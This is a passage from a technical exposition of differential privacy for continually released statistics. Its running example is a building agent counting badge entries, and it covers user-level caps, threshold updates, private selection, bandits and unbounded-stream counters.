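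Averaging no longer works as an attack, because the answers share noise. The subtotal for the first half of the run has a single noise draw, which is part of all 524,288 totals from the midpoint until the minute before the end, so averaging those totals can't remove it. This also limits honest uses of the data. The draw has a standard deviation of 30, so every total in the second year may be too high by 30 or so, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the error.

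The agent should also expect sudden jumps in the published total. At the midpoint, the answer switches from a sum of 19 subtotals to a single new one, and the total typically moves by about 133 because of noise. It sometimes moves downwards, although the real count never falls. The agent should not mistake such a jump for a crowd at the door. For recent activity, the owners can give the agent the noisy subtotals directly, with no further privacy loss. The noise in the count for a block of 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours, then has a standard deviation of only 30, while the difference between two running totals can contain much more noise.

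The binary tree is useful when an event affects all later outputs, as an entry does in a running total. If each event affects only k outputs, adding fresh noise of scale k/ε to each output gives the same total guarantee, and it is more accurate than the two-year tree when k is below about 94. A working day affects 32 of the quarter-hour headcounts, so fresh noise suits them better.

The limit of 2.7 applies to one entry at a time. For the thousand or so entries that Anna makes in two years, group privacy gives only a bound of ε = 1,000. The proof also assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it does not cover cases where the agent's decisions affect who comes to the building.

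## Protecting a whole person over a long stream

The binary tree hides any one of Anna's entries. The owners may also want to promise her that two years of published totals will reveal almost nothing about whether she ever worked in the tower. This stronger guarantee, called user-level privacy, is hard to provide because one person can change a running total so much. Someone who badged in every minute would add about a million entries over two years, as many as everyone else in the building combined. Noise large enough to hide that person would also hide the count, even if the mechanism published only the final total.

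The privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible stream, even an unrealistic one in which someone badges in every minute. So the mechanism must either limit how much each person contributes or publish a statistic that one person's data can't change as much.

### Capping each person's entries

With a cap of τ, the mechanism counts each person's first τ entries and treats later ones as zeros. Adding or removing a person then changes at most τ entries in the capped stream. By group privacy, a tree that protects each entry at ε/τ protects the whole person at ε. Because the mechanism enforces the cap, the guarantee holds however many entries a person makes. But the mechanism must keep an exact tally for every badge, which an intruder could read.

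The cap multiplies the tree's noise by τ and makes the total too low. Dong, Luo and Yi, in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, show that the shortfall is at most the number of people above the cap times the largest excess. Suppose 990 employees make 1,000 entries each in two years, and ten security guards on their rounds make 10,000 each. The true total is 1.09 million. At ε = 1 for a whole person, the basic tree gives these results:

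| Cap per person | Entries left out after two years | Largest standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 990,000 | 13,300 |
| 500 | 590,000 | 66,400 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 133,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.33 million |

A cap high enough to keep everyone's entries, which matters for only ten people, makes the noise larger than the total. A cap of 1,000 is much better. The entries it leaves out would make the total about 8% too low, but the optimised factorisation described earlier would reduce the noise to about 25,000, so the total would otherwise be fairly accurate.

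The shortfall also changes over time, which could mislead the agent. With a cap of 500, the guards drop out of the count after about five weeks. The other employees drop out after a year, and the published total then stays level apart from noise, even though just as many people come in every morning. Resetting the cap every month would keep the total rising, but the guarantee would then cover only one month at a time.

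### Publishing only when the answer has changed

Each person has little influence on some statistics, no matter how often they visit. One example is the record headcount, the largest number of people ever in the building at once. Anna's whole history can change it by at most 1. Publishing it every quarter hour with fresh noise would still use up the privacy budget, because her presence on one busy day could affect every later output. But the record rarely changes, so the mechanism can repeat the old value most of the time.

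Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2010. At each step, their mechanism compares the current answer with the last published one. If the difference is below a threshold, it repeats the old value. Otherwise it publishes the new answer with fresh noise, which it can do at most k times.

The comparison with the threshold needs noise too. Without it, an update could reveal that one particular person had just arrived. Repeating the old value can also leak information. Suppose the answer is close to the threshold with Anna and slightly further away without her, and nothing happens all weekend. If each comparison had only its own independent noise, every step without an update could change an observer's odds that Anna is in the data by a factor of up to e^ε, and m such steps could change them by up to e^(mε).

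The solution is to let the comparisons share some noise. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2026) uses a later and simpler version of the test, which adds one Laplace draw of scale 2/ε to the threshold and keeps it until the next update. Each comparison also gets its own draw of scale 4/ε. To compare the streams with and without Anna, we can raise the threshold's draw by 1. Every step that triggered no update then still triggers none, and the probability density changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), whether the quiet period lasts a minute or a weekend. The step that triggers the update needs a shift of at most 2 in its own noise, which adds another factor of at most e^(ε/2). The 2010 version builds its threshold noise from about log T draws arranged like the tree's subtotals, so it can also withstand an intruder who reads the memory.

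Each update uses part of the privacy budget. For two years of quarter-hour readings at ε = 1, all the comparisons up to a single update are accurate to within about 119 people with 95% probability. If that ε is split across ten updates, the error bound rises to 1,190 people, which is more than the tower's population. A metro network that carries up to a million people at once could use fifty updates, because the error bound of about 6,000 people would still be small relative to the number of passengers.

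The owners have to base the limit k on something they know about the statistic. For example, a statistic that never falls and can't exceed a million can rise by 20,000 at most fifty times. If they set k too low, the mechanism stops when the updates run out. Stopping doesn't harm privacy, because it depends only on how many updates the agent has already seen. But, as with any exhausted budget, the agent then has an increasingly outdated value unless the owners spend a new ε.

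Li and colleagues reduce the number of updates by tolerating a relative error. If the mechanism updates only when the answer has grown by 10%, it needs about 145 updates as the answer grows from one to a million, and only 24 more to reach ten million. They prove this for the privacy of single records. The same test protects a whole person if no person's history can change the statistic by more than 1.

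Dong and colleagues point out that the threshold method doesn't help with the running total of entries. That total can rise by T, so the number of updates times the size of each step must be at least T. Each person's influence is also as large as the cap, so the method does no better than a capped tree.

### Waiting for more people

Each person's influence on an average shrinks as others contribute. Suppose everyone who badges in also says whether the lobby is too cold, and the agent measures the share of yes answers. If Anna has given m of the t answers so far, she can change that share by at most m/t.

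George, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy*, reduce the influence of a person who gives m answers from order m to order √m. They assume all answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The number of yeses among m answers is then usually within a few multiples of √m of its expected value, so the mechanism can clip each person's total to a narrow range around that value. With 1,000 people giving 1,000 answers each, the simplest version allows totals up to about 104 above or below that value. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate may be distorted, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

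This works for sums of many answers, so the mechanism has to withhold answers until it has enough. It uses Anna's first two answers immediately, her third and fourth together, the next four together, then the next eight, and so on. After 1,000 answers, she has contributed ten blocks containing 512 answers, and the other 488 wait until she reaches 1,024. Each person adds about log m blocks, and the estimate always includes at least half the answers.

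The mechanism also needs a private estimate of where to place each window, which requires many different people. One guard's 10,000 answers can't replace them. Until enough people have contributed, the mechanism stores the larger blocks without using them. Under the published formula, at ε = 1 and with a 5% chance of failure, using even the third and fourth answers requires about 2,270 people. In the tower, the agent would get an estimate based only on everyone's first two answers. George and colleagues don't know whether a private mechanism could use the stored answers sooner.

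With enough people, the error is about 1/√t + √M/(tε), up to logarithmic factors, where M is the largest number of answers from any one person. This error shrinks as the stream continues. But neighbouring streams in this model differ only in one person's answers, not in who answers when, so the guarantee hides what Anna thought of the lobby but not how often she came.

### A cap that follows the data

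The best cap for a running total depends on how active people are, which is private and changes over time. Dong and colleagues estimate the best cap while the stream is running. Their mechanism starts with a cap of 2 and uses a noisy threshold test on the number of people above the cap. Anna's whole history can change that number by at most 1. When the number is clearly above zero, the mechanism doubles the cap and starts a new counter.

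Over a long quiet period, noise alone would eventually trigger the test, so the mechanism subtracts a safety margin that grows with log t. A few people may then exceed the cap unnoticed, but the shortfall stays roughly proportional to κ, the largest number of entries anyone has made so far. Each new test and counter gets a smaller share of the budget, and the shares never add up to more than ε. The owners don't need to know a maximum in advance. If someone with a huge number of entries appears, the totals become less accurate, but everyone keeps the same protection.

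The total error is about κ/ε times logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in general, because any private mechanism has error of order κ either on the given data or on the same data with the busiest person removed.

The logarithmic factors are too large for a small building, however. At ε = 1, the basic version would need roughly 2,000 people above the cap before raising the cap from 4 to 8. The tower has half that many people, so its published total would level off within days.

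The method works much better on large datasets. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues with 50 million time steps, a million users and ε = 2, the running count had a median error of 0.2% to 0.5%. On web searches, two sets of film ratings and a collection of Reddit posts, the median error was between 3% and 9%. These figures leave out the best and worst fifth of runs at each time. A fixed cap near the true maximum, which nobody could know in advance, had median errors from 6.5% to 1,140%. The worst result was on the Reddit data, where one account had written about a tenth of the 3.85 million posts. A cap that high requires enough noise to hide that many posts from one account.

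### Answers that swing too often

A small influence at each moment isn't always enough. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a count of people who have been seen an odd number of times. Anna can change this count by at most 1, so publishing it once requires an average error of only 1/ε. But suppose all thousand people badge in each morning and again after lunch. The count rises from 0 to 1,000 every morning and falls back to 0 every afternoon, which makes 500 swings a year.

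Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε such as 1, if a function of n people's data can jump by d at least k times, every user-level private stream must have an error of order dk/n. This holds for k up to about n. With more jumps, the error is of order d. For the tower, dk/n is 500 after one year.

To see why, divide the stream into k intervals with one jump in each. In each interval, the entries that cause the jump can come either before or after a quiet period. These choices give 2^k different streams, and any two of them have answers that differ by d at some moment. If every output is less than d/2 from the true answer, an observer can tell which stream produced the outputs.

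The rest of the proof follows the argument for the log T bound on running counts, with a group of n people in place of ten entries. If a mechanism were this accurate in at least half of its runs, the 2^k probabilities would add up to more than 1 once k exceeds about 1.44εn. If there are fewer jumps, the proof splits each into smaller ones until there are enough, which gives the bound of order dk/n.

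At ε = 1, the argument for full swings applies after about 1,440 swings, or roughly three years. From then on, the mechanism can't guarantee an error below 500, so its guarantee is no better than that of always publishing 500. With the stronger privacy of ε = 0.1, the argument applies after 144 swings, or less than four months.

### People who come and go

The headcount, a count of distinct people who come and go, is a milder case of the same problem. At item level, Jain and colleagues achieve an error of about √w, up to a limit of T^(1/3), where w is the maximum flippancy. This is the best possible error apart from logarithmic factors.

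The mechanism adapts the binary tree so that each subtotal holds the change in the headcount over an interval instead of the number of entries. Someone who switches at most w times affects at most w subtotals of each length, each by at most 1. With normal noise, the standard deviation for each subtotal is therefore roughly proportional to √(w log T). The mechanism limits each person to w switches before counting, so the guarantee holds even if someone switches more often.

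Whether the tree helps depends on how often people switch. These examples use two years of quarter-hour outputs at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If the system counts the names on the payroll and each person joins once and leaves once, the tree's largest standard deviation is about 100. Fresh noise on every output would need a standard deviation of about 1,100, because one person could be on the payroll at all 70,080 readings. For the headcount, Anna switches 2,000 times but is present at only 16,000 readings. Even if nobody exceeds those figures, the standard deviation is about 2,000 for the tree and 530 for fresh noise. Both are too large for a building with a thousand people, though an error of 530 would hardly matter in a metro network carrying half a million.

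*Private Counting of Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model and Extensions* (Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner, 2024) uses a simpler algorithm, which repeats the last published count until a noisy threshold test detects a clear change. Its accuracy depends on the total flippancy K, the number of switches across all people. With a threshold of h, it makes at most about K/h updates. Under pure privacy, the noise in the test grows in proportion to the number of updates, so it matches the threshold when h is about √K, and the error is also about √K. Under approximate privacy, the noise grows only as the square root of the number of updates, which gives an error of about K^(1/3). Both error rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

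If K is unknown, the algorithm starts with a small guess. Whenever the updates run out, it doubles the guess and restarts with a smaller part of the budget, which increases the error by a factor of about (log K)². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this simpler algorithm is more accurate than the tree when K is below w^1.5. In the tower, w is 1,000 and K is about a million for one year, so the tree has the better rate. The simpler algorithm would do better if only about thirty people came and went that often.

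Henzinger and colleagues also show that choosing event-level privacy may not reduce the error when entries and exits can be inconsistent. Like the missed entry described earlier, one extra exit at the start keeps all of Anna's visits out of the count. If a mechanism's output depends only on the true counts, as it did in every method known at the time, hiding that one exit at ε also hides her whole history at 2ε, so the mechanism can't avoid the item-level error.

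*Skirting Additive Error Barriers for Private Turnstile Streams* (Aamand, Chen and Silwal, 2026) avoids the large additive error in another way, by letting the estimate also be wrong by a multiplicative factor. Both the factor and the additive error then grow only as powers of log T. The better of the paper's bounds is (log T)² for each, or about 400 before constants for a million time steps, which is far too loose for managing a building. The result also covers only single events. Aamand and colleagues report that a concurrent paper rules out the same improvement at item level, where the factor times the additive error must be at least about T^(1/3.5). Another concurrent paper replaces the tree with better matrix factorisations, but this improves only the constants.

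In all these results, useful accuracy over a long run at a fixed ε requires a limit on either how much one person's whole history can change the series of answers or how often the answer changes. Capping entries creates the first limit by discarding data. A record that can only rise to a known maximum already has the second limit. The number of people seen an odd number of times has neither, so the owners would have to publish it less often or stop promising to protect a whole person.

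## Choosing the best option from a private stream

An agent often tracks several totals only to act on the largest, such as when it decides which dish a canteen should cook or which entrance needs a second guard. The counts can be inexact as long as the agent still picks a good option. Choosing once is easier than counting, because a choice contains less information than a list of totals. But maintaining a good choice throughout a long stream can be much harder than keeping one running count.

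Suppose everyone who badges in fills in a form that lists d options and may tick as many as they like. In two years that makes about a million forms, one per time step, so T is about 2²⁰. Event-level privacy hides one form with all its ticks. Jain and colleagues, who proposed recomputing a statistic at intervals to save budget, study two problems of this kind. Let x_i[j] be 1 if form i has a tick for option j, and 0 otherwise. MaxSum asks, after every form t, for the highest of the d running totals,

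max_j (x₁[j] + … + x_t[j]).

In SumSelect, the mechanism must identify the option with that total. Its error at each step is the highest total minus the total of the option it chose, so picking a runner-up three ticks behind gives an error of 3. In both problems, a mechanism's overall error is its largest error at any step.

When only one answer is needed, at the end of the stream, adding Laplace noise to the highest total solves MaxSum with an error of about 1/ε, because one form can change that total by at most 1. The exponential mechanism solves SumSelect by picking option j with probability proportional to exp(ε·c_j/2), where c_j is the option's total, so it is very unlikely to pick an option far below the highest. At ε = 1 with d options, the chosen option's total is below the highest by at most 2(ln d + 3) with 95% probability, which is about 9 ticks for four options and 24 for ten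 thousand.

Continual answers cost far more. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Problem | One answer | Every step, approximate privacy | Every step, pure privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSum | 1/ε | smaller of (T/ε²)^(1/3) and √d/ε | smaller of √(T/ε) and d/ε |
| SumSelect | (log d)/ε | smaller of (T log² d/ε²)^(1/3) and √d/ε | smaller of √(T log d/ε) and d/ε |

The error also never has to exceed T, since a mechanism that ignores the data achieves that. Jain and colleagues prove that no mechanism can improve on these rates. With enough options, the error of a continual choice therefore grows as a power of T, while the error of a single running count can be kept to a power of log T.

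### How one question becomes many

The proof uses a mechanism for MaxSum to solve a harder problem: estimating all d attribute sums of n private records, not just the highest. The mechanism receives the private records, followed by n made-up records that have a 1 only for the first attribute. No other sum can now exceed the first, so the published maximum minus n estimates the first attribute's sum over the private records. Another n made-up records, with a 1 for every attribute except the first, add n to each of the other sums, so all the sums have now grown by the same amount. Repeating this for each attribute produces estimates of all d sums.

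Each private record enters the stream only once, and the made-up records contain nothing private, so the d estimates together are as private as the mechanism's transcript. Earlier research showed that any approximately private method for publishing d sums must have an error of at least order √d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. A MaxSum mechanism must have an error of at least the same order, because a more accurate one could be used to publish d sums with less error than this bound allows.

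This argument needs a stream of about 2dn steps, with n about √d/ε. If d is larger than about (εT)^(2/3), the stream is too short to reach every attribute, so the proof uses only about (εT)^(2/3) of them, and √d/ε becomes T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3). For SumSelect, the made-up records raise one block of options at a time. The mechanism then has to output the best option in each block in turn, which answers many separate selection problems about the same people.

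### Four dishes or ten thousand books

Two simple mechanisms match the bounds up to logarithmic factors. One recomputes the choice at intervals, using a private selection method such as the exponential mechanism. The other runs a binary tree for each option and picks the option with the highest noisy total. A single form can tick all d options, so it can affect d times as many subtotals as it would with one tree. With Gaussian noise, each subtotal therefore needs √d times the standard deviation.

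The next table compares them over the two years at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, using the zCDP rule for the budget. Each continual figure is an upper bound on the mechanism's shortfall that holds at every step with at least 95% probability.

| Method | 4 dishes | 10,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at the end | 9 | 24 |
| One tree per option | 1,700 | 106,000 |
| Recomputing at the best interval | 3,000 | 4,200 |

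The trees are better for the dishes. If the favourite leads by 20,000 ticks after two years, the agent will almost certainly find it. In the first week, though, there are only about 10,000 forms, and a shortfall of 1,700 could mean the agent chooses a dish that is well behind the favourite.

The trees don't work for choosing a book, because when the most popular title has 10,000 ticks, noise can easily put a book that nobody wants at the top. Recomputing the choice about every 1,500 forms guarantees a book with at least 5,800 ticks in the same case. The choice stays fixed between updates, so it may be about a day out of date.

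If we ignore constants and logarithms, the two methods should perform equally well at about (εT)^(2/3), or 10,000, options. This calculation includes them, and recomputing is better from about a dozen options. A matrix factorisation with less noise than the binary tree would raise that threshold to more than a hundred.

### Following the best adviser

Choosing privately can be much easier when the options have separate data. Dwork and colleagues showed this in 2010 for the problem of following expert advice. At each step, an algorithm called the combiner follows one of n experts, then receives a loss between 0 and 1 for each expert's advice. The combiner's regret is its own total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss.

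In the tower, the experts could be ten department managers who forecast lift demand every quarter hour. Their forecasts may reveal confidential meetings. The mechanism receives every forecast and its loss, but the agent sees only whose forecast the mechanism follows. The privacy guarantee covers one manager's forecast at one step.

Always following the manager with the lowest cost so far can fail badly, because costs can alternate so that each new leader does poorly at the next step. The perturbed-leader rule, from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, avoids this with randomness. At each step, it draws a number p(i) for each expert i from an exponential distribution with parameter γ, and follows the expert with the lowest value of

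C(i) − p(i),

where C(i) is the expert's total cost so far. Its regret is at most about γ times the best expert's cost plus (log n)/γ. Dwork and colleagues replace each C(i) with a private running count. This adds regret of order

log n · log^1.5 T / ε.

The derivation of this term uses the fact that the counter's noise has the same distribution at every step. When the costs don't depend on the combiner's choices, its expected total cost would therefore be the same if the mechanism drew each expert's noise once and kept it for the whole run. This permanent noise acts like a false record of costs from before the first step. It can add no more to the combiner's total cost than the gap between the highest and lowest noise values among the experts.

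At ε = 1, with a decision every 15 minutes for two years, the noise in each manager's count has a standard deviation of 108. For ten managers, the gap between the largest and smallest noise values averages about 330. If the best manager's forecasts have a total loss of 10,000, the rule's regret is about 300 without privacy, so privacy roughly doubles it. Both amounts are small relative to the 70,000 decisions.

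Dwork and colleagues remark in a footnote that no useful result is possible at user level, where the guarantee would have to hide everything one expert ever does. To see why, suppose the experts are two managers, the first always right and the second always wrong, and the mechanism follows the first with probability p. Changing the first manager's whole record to "always wrong" can lower that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and then changing the second manager's record to "always right" can lower it by at most the same factor again. The mechanism therefore still follows the first manager, who is now always wrong, with probability at least p·e^(−2ε). Whatever p is, in one of the two situations the mechanism chooses wrongly in at least a share 1/(1 + e^(2ε)) of all steps. That is 12% at ε = 1 and 45% at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

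### One count or all of them

The extra regret grows only as log n, while the SumSelect error can grow as √d, because the protected events differ. A manager's forecast at one step affects only that manager's count, so the trees need no more noise for ten thousand managers than for ten. The log n comes from the largest of n independent noise values. In SumSelect, one form can have ticks for all d options, so the noise has to hide changes to d counts at once. The lower bound for SumSelect depends on records like these.

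The two problems also measure success differently. Regret adds up the losses from all the choices, so a few bad ones matter little, whereas SumSelect is measured by the worst shortfall at any step. But the √d comes from the number of ticks each form allows. If each form allowed only one tick, the shortfall for the trees with ten thousand books would be about 1,100 instead of 106,000.

*Differentially Private Histograms under Continual Observation* (Rivera Cardoso and Rogers, 2022) organises its algorithms around this distinction. Its example is a pharmacy, where one purchase can include several drugs. If no purchase includes more than Δ₀ drugs, Gaussian noise has to grow only as √Δ₀, however many drugs the pharmacy sells. When there is no such limit, the algorithms publish only the top k items and update the list only when an item that should be on it is missing. The privacy loss then depends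 on how often the list changes. This works well when the top items rarely change, but they change often in the streams that Jain and colleagues constructed for their proof.

### Accepting a relative error

Li and colleagues show that the harsh bounds depend on measuring error only in absolute terms. They let the chosen option's total fall short of the highest total by a fraction γ of the highest total, plus a fixed amount α. For choosing the largest total, α can then be about 1/(ε√γ) under approximate privacy, or 1/(εγ) under pure privacy, up to powers of log d and log T. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

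As with the running estimates, the mechanism needs few updates, because the highest total has to grow by a factor of about 1 + γ between updates.

This is a large improvement in growth rates, but it wouldn't help the tower. With the constants in the published algorithm, ten thousand books and γ = 0.1, α is about 350,000 ticks over the two years, compared with 4,200 from recomputing. The new guarantee becomes better only once a stream reaches about a trillion forms, though a more careful analysis could reduce the constants. The method also requires totals that never fall. Li and colleagues show that allowing a relative error no longer improves the additive error if records can subtract from a total.

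Suppose the agent wants to send a delivery to the entrance with the fewest visitors so far. With absolute error, finding the smallest total is equivalent to finding the largest, because swapping ones and zeros turns one problem into the other. The swap doesn't work with relative error, because 10% of a small total is much less than 10% of a large one. Each update may also switch to an entrance with an even smaller total, so the minimum may not have grown even after a series of updates.

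Li and colleagues still find that the error is small if the stream is fixed in advance. The exponential mechanism chooses at random among the quietest entrances, and a fixed stream can't depend on that choice. To make most of the possible choices wrong, the stream has to add visitors to most of the quiet entrances, which raises the minimum visitor count after a limited number of updates.

This argument fails if people respond to the choice. For example, when the agent sends deliveries to the quietest entrance, that entrance stops being quiet and the mechanism has to find another. For streams that can change in response to earlier choices, Li and colleagues prove that allowing relative error does not help significantly, and the error is again about the smaller of √d/ε and T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) under approximate privacy.

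The proof starts with private records in which nearly half of the options have a total of zero, and the secret is which options these are. Whenever the mechanism chooses an option, an attacker adds ones to it until it is no longer acceptable. If the error were small, each new choice would reveal another option with a total of zero, until the attacker knew most of the secret.

### Learning from the people it advises

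So far, the mechanism has learned how every option performed, including those it didn't choose. In a multi-armed bandit problem, there are K options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. At each step the mechanism pulls one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Regret is now the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a common non-private method, calculates a plausible upper limit for each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest limit. Arms with little data have high limits, so the algorithm keeps trying them until their averages are more certain. Private versions take the averages from tree counters. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) gave the first lower bound on the extra regret that privacy causes. According to *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design*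 (2024), this bound is of order K log T/ε for pure privacy, and Sajed and Sheffet matched it in 2019 by testing arms in batches and eliminating the weaker ones. For K = 4 arms, T = 1,000,000 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 550 lost rewards, ignoring constants.

Most advice should also depend on who receives it. In a contextual bandit problem, each user first provides information about themselves, called a context. Suppose an app suggests a route to each person who enters the tower. The context is whether they need step-free access, and the reward is whether the route worked for them. Shariff and Sheffet prove that ordinary differential privacy makes regret grow in proportion to T in contextual bandit problems.

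This is because the list of suggestions includes Anna's own. If that list must look nearly the same whatever her context is, her suggestion can hardly depend on her needs. Suppose half of all users need the ramp and the others need the stairs. At ε = 0.1, no mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy can give the right suggestion with an average probability above 0.525. Randomised response already reaches this limit, and learning cannot raise it.

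Shariff and Sheffet therefore use joint differential privacy, which leaves each user's own suggestion out of the comparison. Let x and x′ differ only in user t's context and reward, and let M₋ₜ be the list of suggestions to everyone else. The mechanism must satisfy

Pr[M₋ₜ(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ₜ(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suggestions made before Anna arrives can't depend on her data, and her own suggestion can use her exact context, so the condition applies only to suggestions made after hers.

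In the linear version of the problem, a user's expected reward is a weighted sum of features that describe the context and the action. To estimate the weights, the learner needs two running sums, one of the products of the features with each other and one of the features multiplied by the rewards. Shariff and Sheffet keep both sums in a tree with either normal noise or Wishart noise (a random matrix), and choose actions by a linear form of the UCB rule. Their regret matches the lower bound up to powers of log T, according to *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design*.

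Reinforcement learning extends this to actions that affect what happens next, such as a series of directions through the building. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites Vietri and colleagues (2020) as an early example of privacy guarantees in this setting. If a learner keeps private counts of how often each action follows each situation, one person's journey of H steps can change up to H of them, so protecting the whole journey takes more noise as H grows.

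Joint differential privacy hides Anna's context and reward from the other users, even if they all pool their suggestions, but not from anyone who sees her own suggestion. A guard who sees the app send her to the ramp can infer that she needs it, and so can a building agent that receives a log of all suggestions. If the agent receives suggestions only for the visitors it escorts, and Anna isn't one of them, the guarantee protects her from it, however long it keeps them. But each of her visits counts as a new user here, so the bound on her total privacy loss grows with each visit, as it does for any repeated event.

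The learner sees every context, so users have to trust whoever runs it. Local privacy removes that need because each phone adds its own noise. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* reports that local privacy increases regret much more than joint privacy does.

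## Streams with no fixed end

The binary tree needs the stream's length, T, in advance, but the tower's owners can't supply it if they want the agent to run indefinitely. One crude solution is to choose a very distant end. At ε = 1, a tree planned for 2⁴⁰ minutes, about two million years, gives counts whose noise has a standard deviation of up to 259 during the first two years, compared with 133 for a tree planned for exactly two years. Better methods come much closer to 133 and work for streams of any length.

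### Intervals that double in length

*Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) presents a counter that works without a known T. It divides the stream into intervals that double in length: minute 1, minutes 2–3, minutes 4–7, minutes 8–15 and so on. Each interval has its own tree, with noise suited to its length. The running total is the sum of the noisy totals for the finished intervals and the current tree's count so far. In minute 13, for example, the mechanism adds the totals for 1, 2–3 and 4–7 to the current tree's subtotals for 8–11 and 12–13.

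For a stream without an end, the privacy inequality has to hold for the first t outputs, for every t. Anna's entry at any given minute falls in exactly one interval, so it affects only one tree. Every tree can therefore use the full ε, and the transcript protects her entry at ε however long the stream continues.

The original method splits ε between the trees and the totals of finished intervals. But each tree already contains a noisy total for its whole interval, and reusing that total doesn't increase the privacy loss. The table gives the largest standard deviation up to each point for the version that reuses these totals, at ε = 1 with one reading a minute.

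| Time elapsed | Doubling intervals | Tree planned for 2 years | Tree planned for 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 49 | 94 | 107 |
| 23 days | 91 | 115 | 131 |
| 2 years | 142 | 133 | 152 |
| 16 years | 176 | has run out | 163 |

At first, the doubling method is more accurate than the planned trees because its early trees are small. After two years, its error is 7% higher than it would have been if the owners had known the end date.

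One drawback is that the error is uneven. In the interval starting after about one year, the standard deviation begins at 76 and rises as high as 142. An agent that sets alarms based on the size of the noise would have to adjust them from minute to minute.

If the owners only need the number of entries since midnight, rather than a total since the first day, the mechanism can start a new tree every day. Each entry still affects only one tree, and the standard deviation never exceeds about 49, however long the agent runs.

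### A smoother counter and a correction

*Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) aims for a counter whose error grows smoothly. It starts with the square-root factorisation of A, in which L = R. The nth number in the first column of R is about 1/√(πn), so its square is about 1/(πn), and the sum of these squares grows without limit. The sensitivity therefore keeps growing, and no fixed amount of noise is enough for an endless stream.

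Their solution makes the numbers in R shrink slightly faster. The nth number becomes approximately

(1/√(πn)) · (ln n)^(−1/2) · (2 ln ln n)^(−1/2−α),

for some α > 0. The sum of the squares is now finite. L contains the opposite adjustment, so LR still equals A and the counter still estimates the running totals. Dividing by a small power of n would also make the sum finite, but the error would then grow as a power of t. With the logarithmic factors, the variance at step t is at most of order

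(log t)² · (log log t)^(1+2α).

This bound depends on the time elapsed rather than a planned end time. It is larger than the doubling method's (log t)² bound by a factor that grows extremely slowly. The counter has to store about t numbers instead of log t, which is practical for one reading a minute.

Jacobsen and Fawaz found that, with tuned parameters, the variance was less than twice that of the square-root method, which requires the stream's length in advance, for up to 2³² steps, or more than 8,000 years at one step a minute. The standard deviation is therefore at most about 41% higher. By comparison, planning the square-root method for a billion steps and stopping after a million would raise its variance by nearly half.

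A version of the paper dated November 2026 contains corrected code and test results. The code behind the version published at NeurIPS in 2025 had a numerical integration error that made its privacy weaker than intended, by an amount the correction doesn't specify. The theorem doesn't depend on the faulty calculation.

The noise has to match the sum of an infinite series, which the corrected appendix computes as an integral. The integrand grows without limit near one end, where a simple numerical method can miss much of the area. For one parameter choice in the paper, the sum is 16.6, and the paper's approximation for the tail implies that about 15 of this comes from terms beyond the four-billionth. If a program underestimates the sum, it adds too little noise. Nobody would notice the error from the published totals, because they would only look more accurate.

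### Losses that grow with the length of the stream

Some mechanisms can't keep both error and privacy loss under control forever. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) uses a definition in which the first t outputs satisfy (ε(t), δ)-differential privacy, where ε(t) may grow with t and δ is fixed.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if some event happens, such as a product launching on time. Companies including Google and Hewlett-Packard have run such markets among their employees. An employee who doubts that her team will finish on time may not want her colleagues to see her bet against it. But an automated market maker sets the price from the net number of shares sold so far, so anyone watching the price can work out each trade. The market maker can hide individual trades by adding noise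 to that number.

Traders can profit from this noise. Suppose a trader buys when the noise pushes the price below 60 cents and sells when it pushes the price above. If 60 cents is the right price, she expects to gain at least some fixed amount each time the price is well away from it. The market maker pays for these gains, so its expected loss can stay bounded forever only if the probabilities of a large deviation at each step have a finite sum.

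But privacy requires some large deviations. The output after the trader's usual trade must, with probability at least on the order of e^(−ε(t)), resemble the output after a trade that would have moved the market to a different price. The sum of e^(−ε(t)) over all steps must therefore be finite too. If e^(ε(t)) grew only in proportion to t, this sum would grow without bound, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

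So the factor by which the odds can change has to grow faster than the number of trades. Cummings and colleagues prove this for noise that doesn't depend on the current trade, and consider such markets impractical where privacy matters. A running count avoids the problem because its error can grow slowly, while the market maker can't accept a loss that keeps growing.

### Protection that declines with age

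Another approach is to let the guarantee weaken separately for each event as it gets older. This suits data that become less sensitive, if a visit a minute ago reveals more than a visit last week. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, study this for running counts. If x and x′ differ only at step j, the first τ outputs must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·g(τ−j)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

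where g(d) is a function that never decreases as the age d rises. Adding fresh Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every running total achieves this with g(d) = d, because each new total containing Anna's entry can add ε to her loss.

Their main mechanism slows this growth. Like the tree that withstands an intruder, it adds to each output the noise of every time block that contains the current minute. A block of length 2^ℓ gets noise of scale (1 + ℓ)^(1−λ)/ε, where λ determines how quickly protection declines. To hide an entry from d minutes ago, the proof shifts the noise in a set of blocks that exactly covers the time since then. It needs at most two blocks of each length, so g(d) is at most

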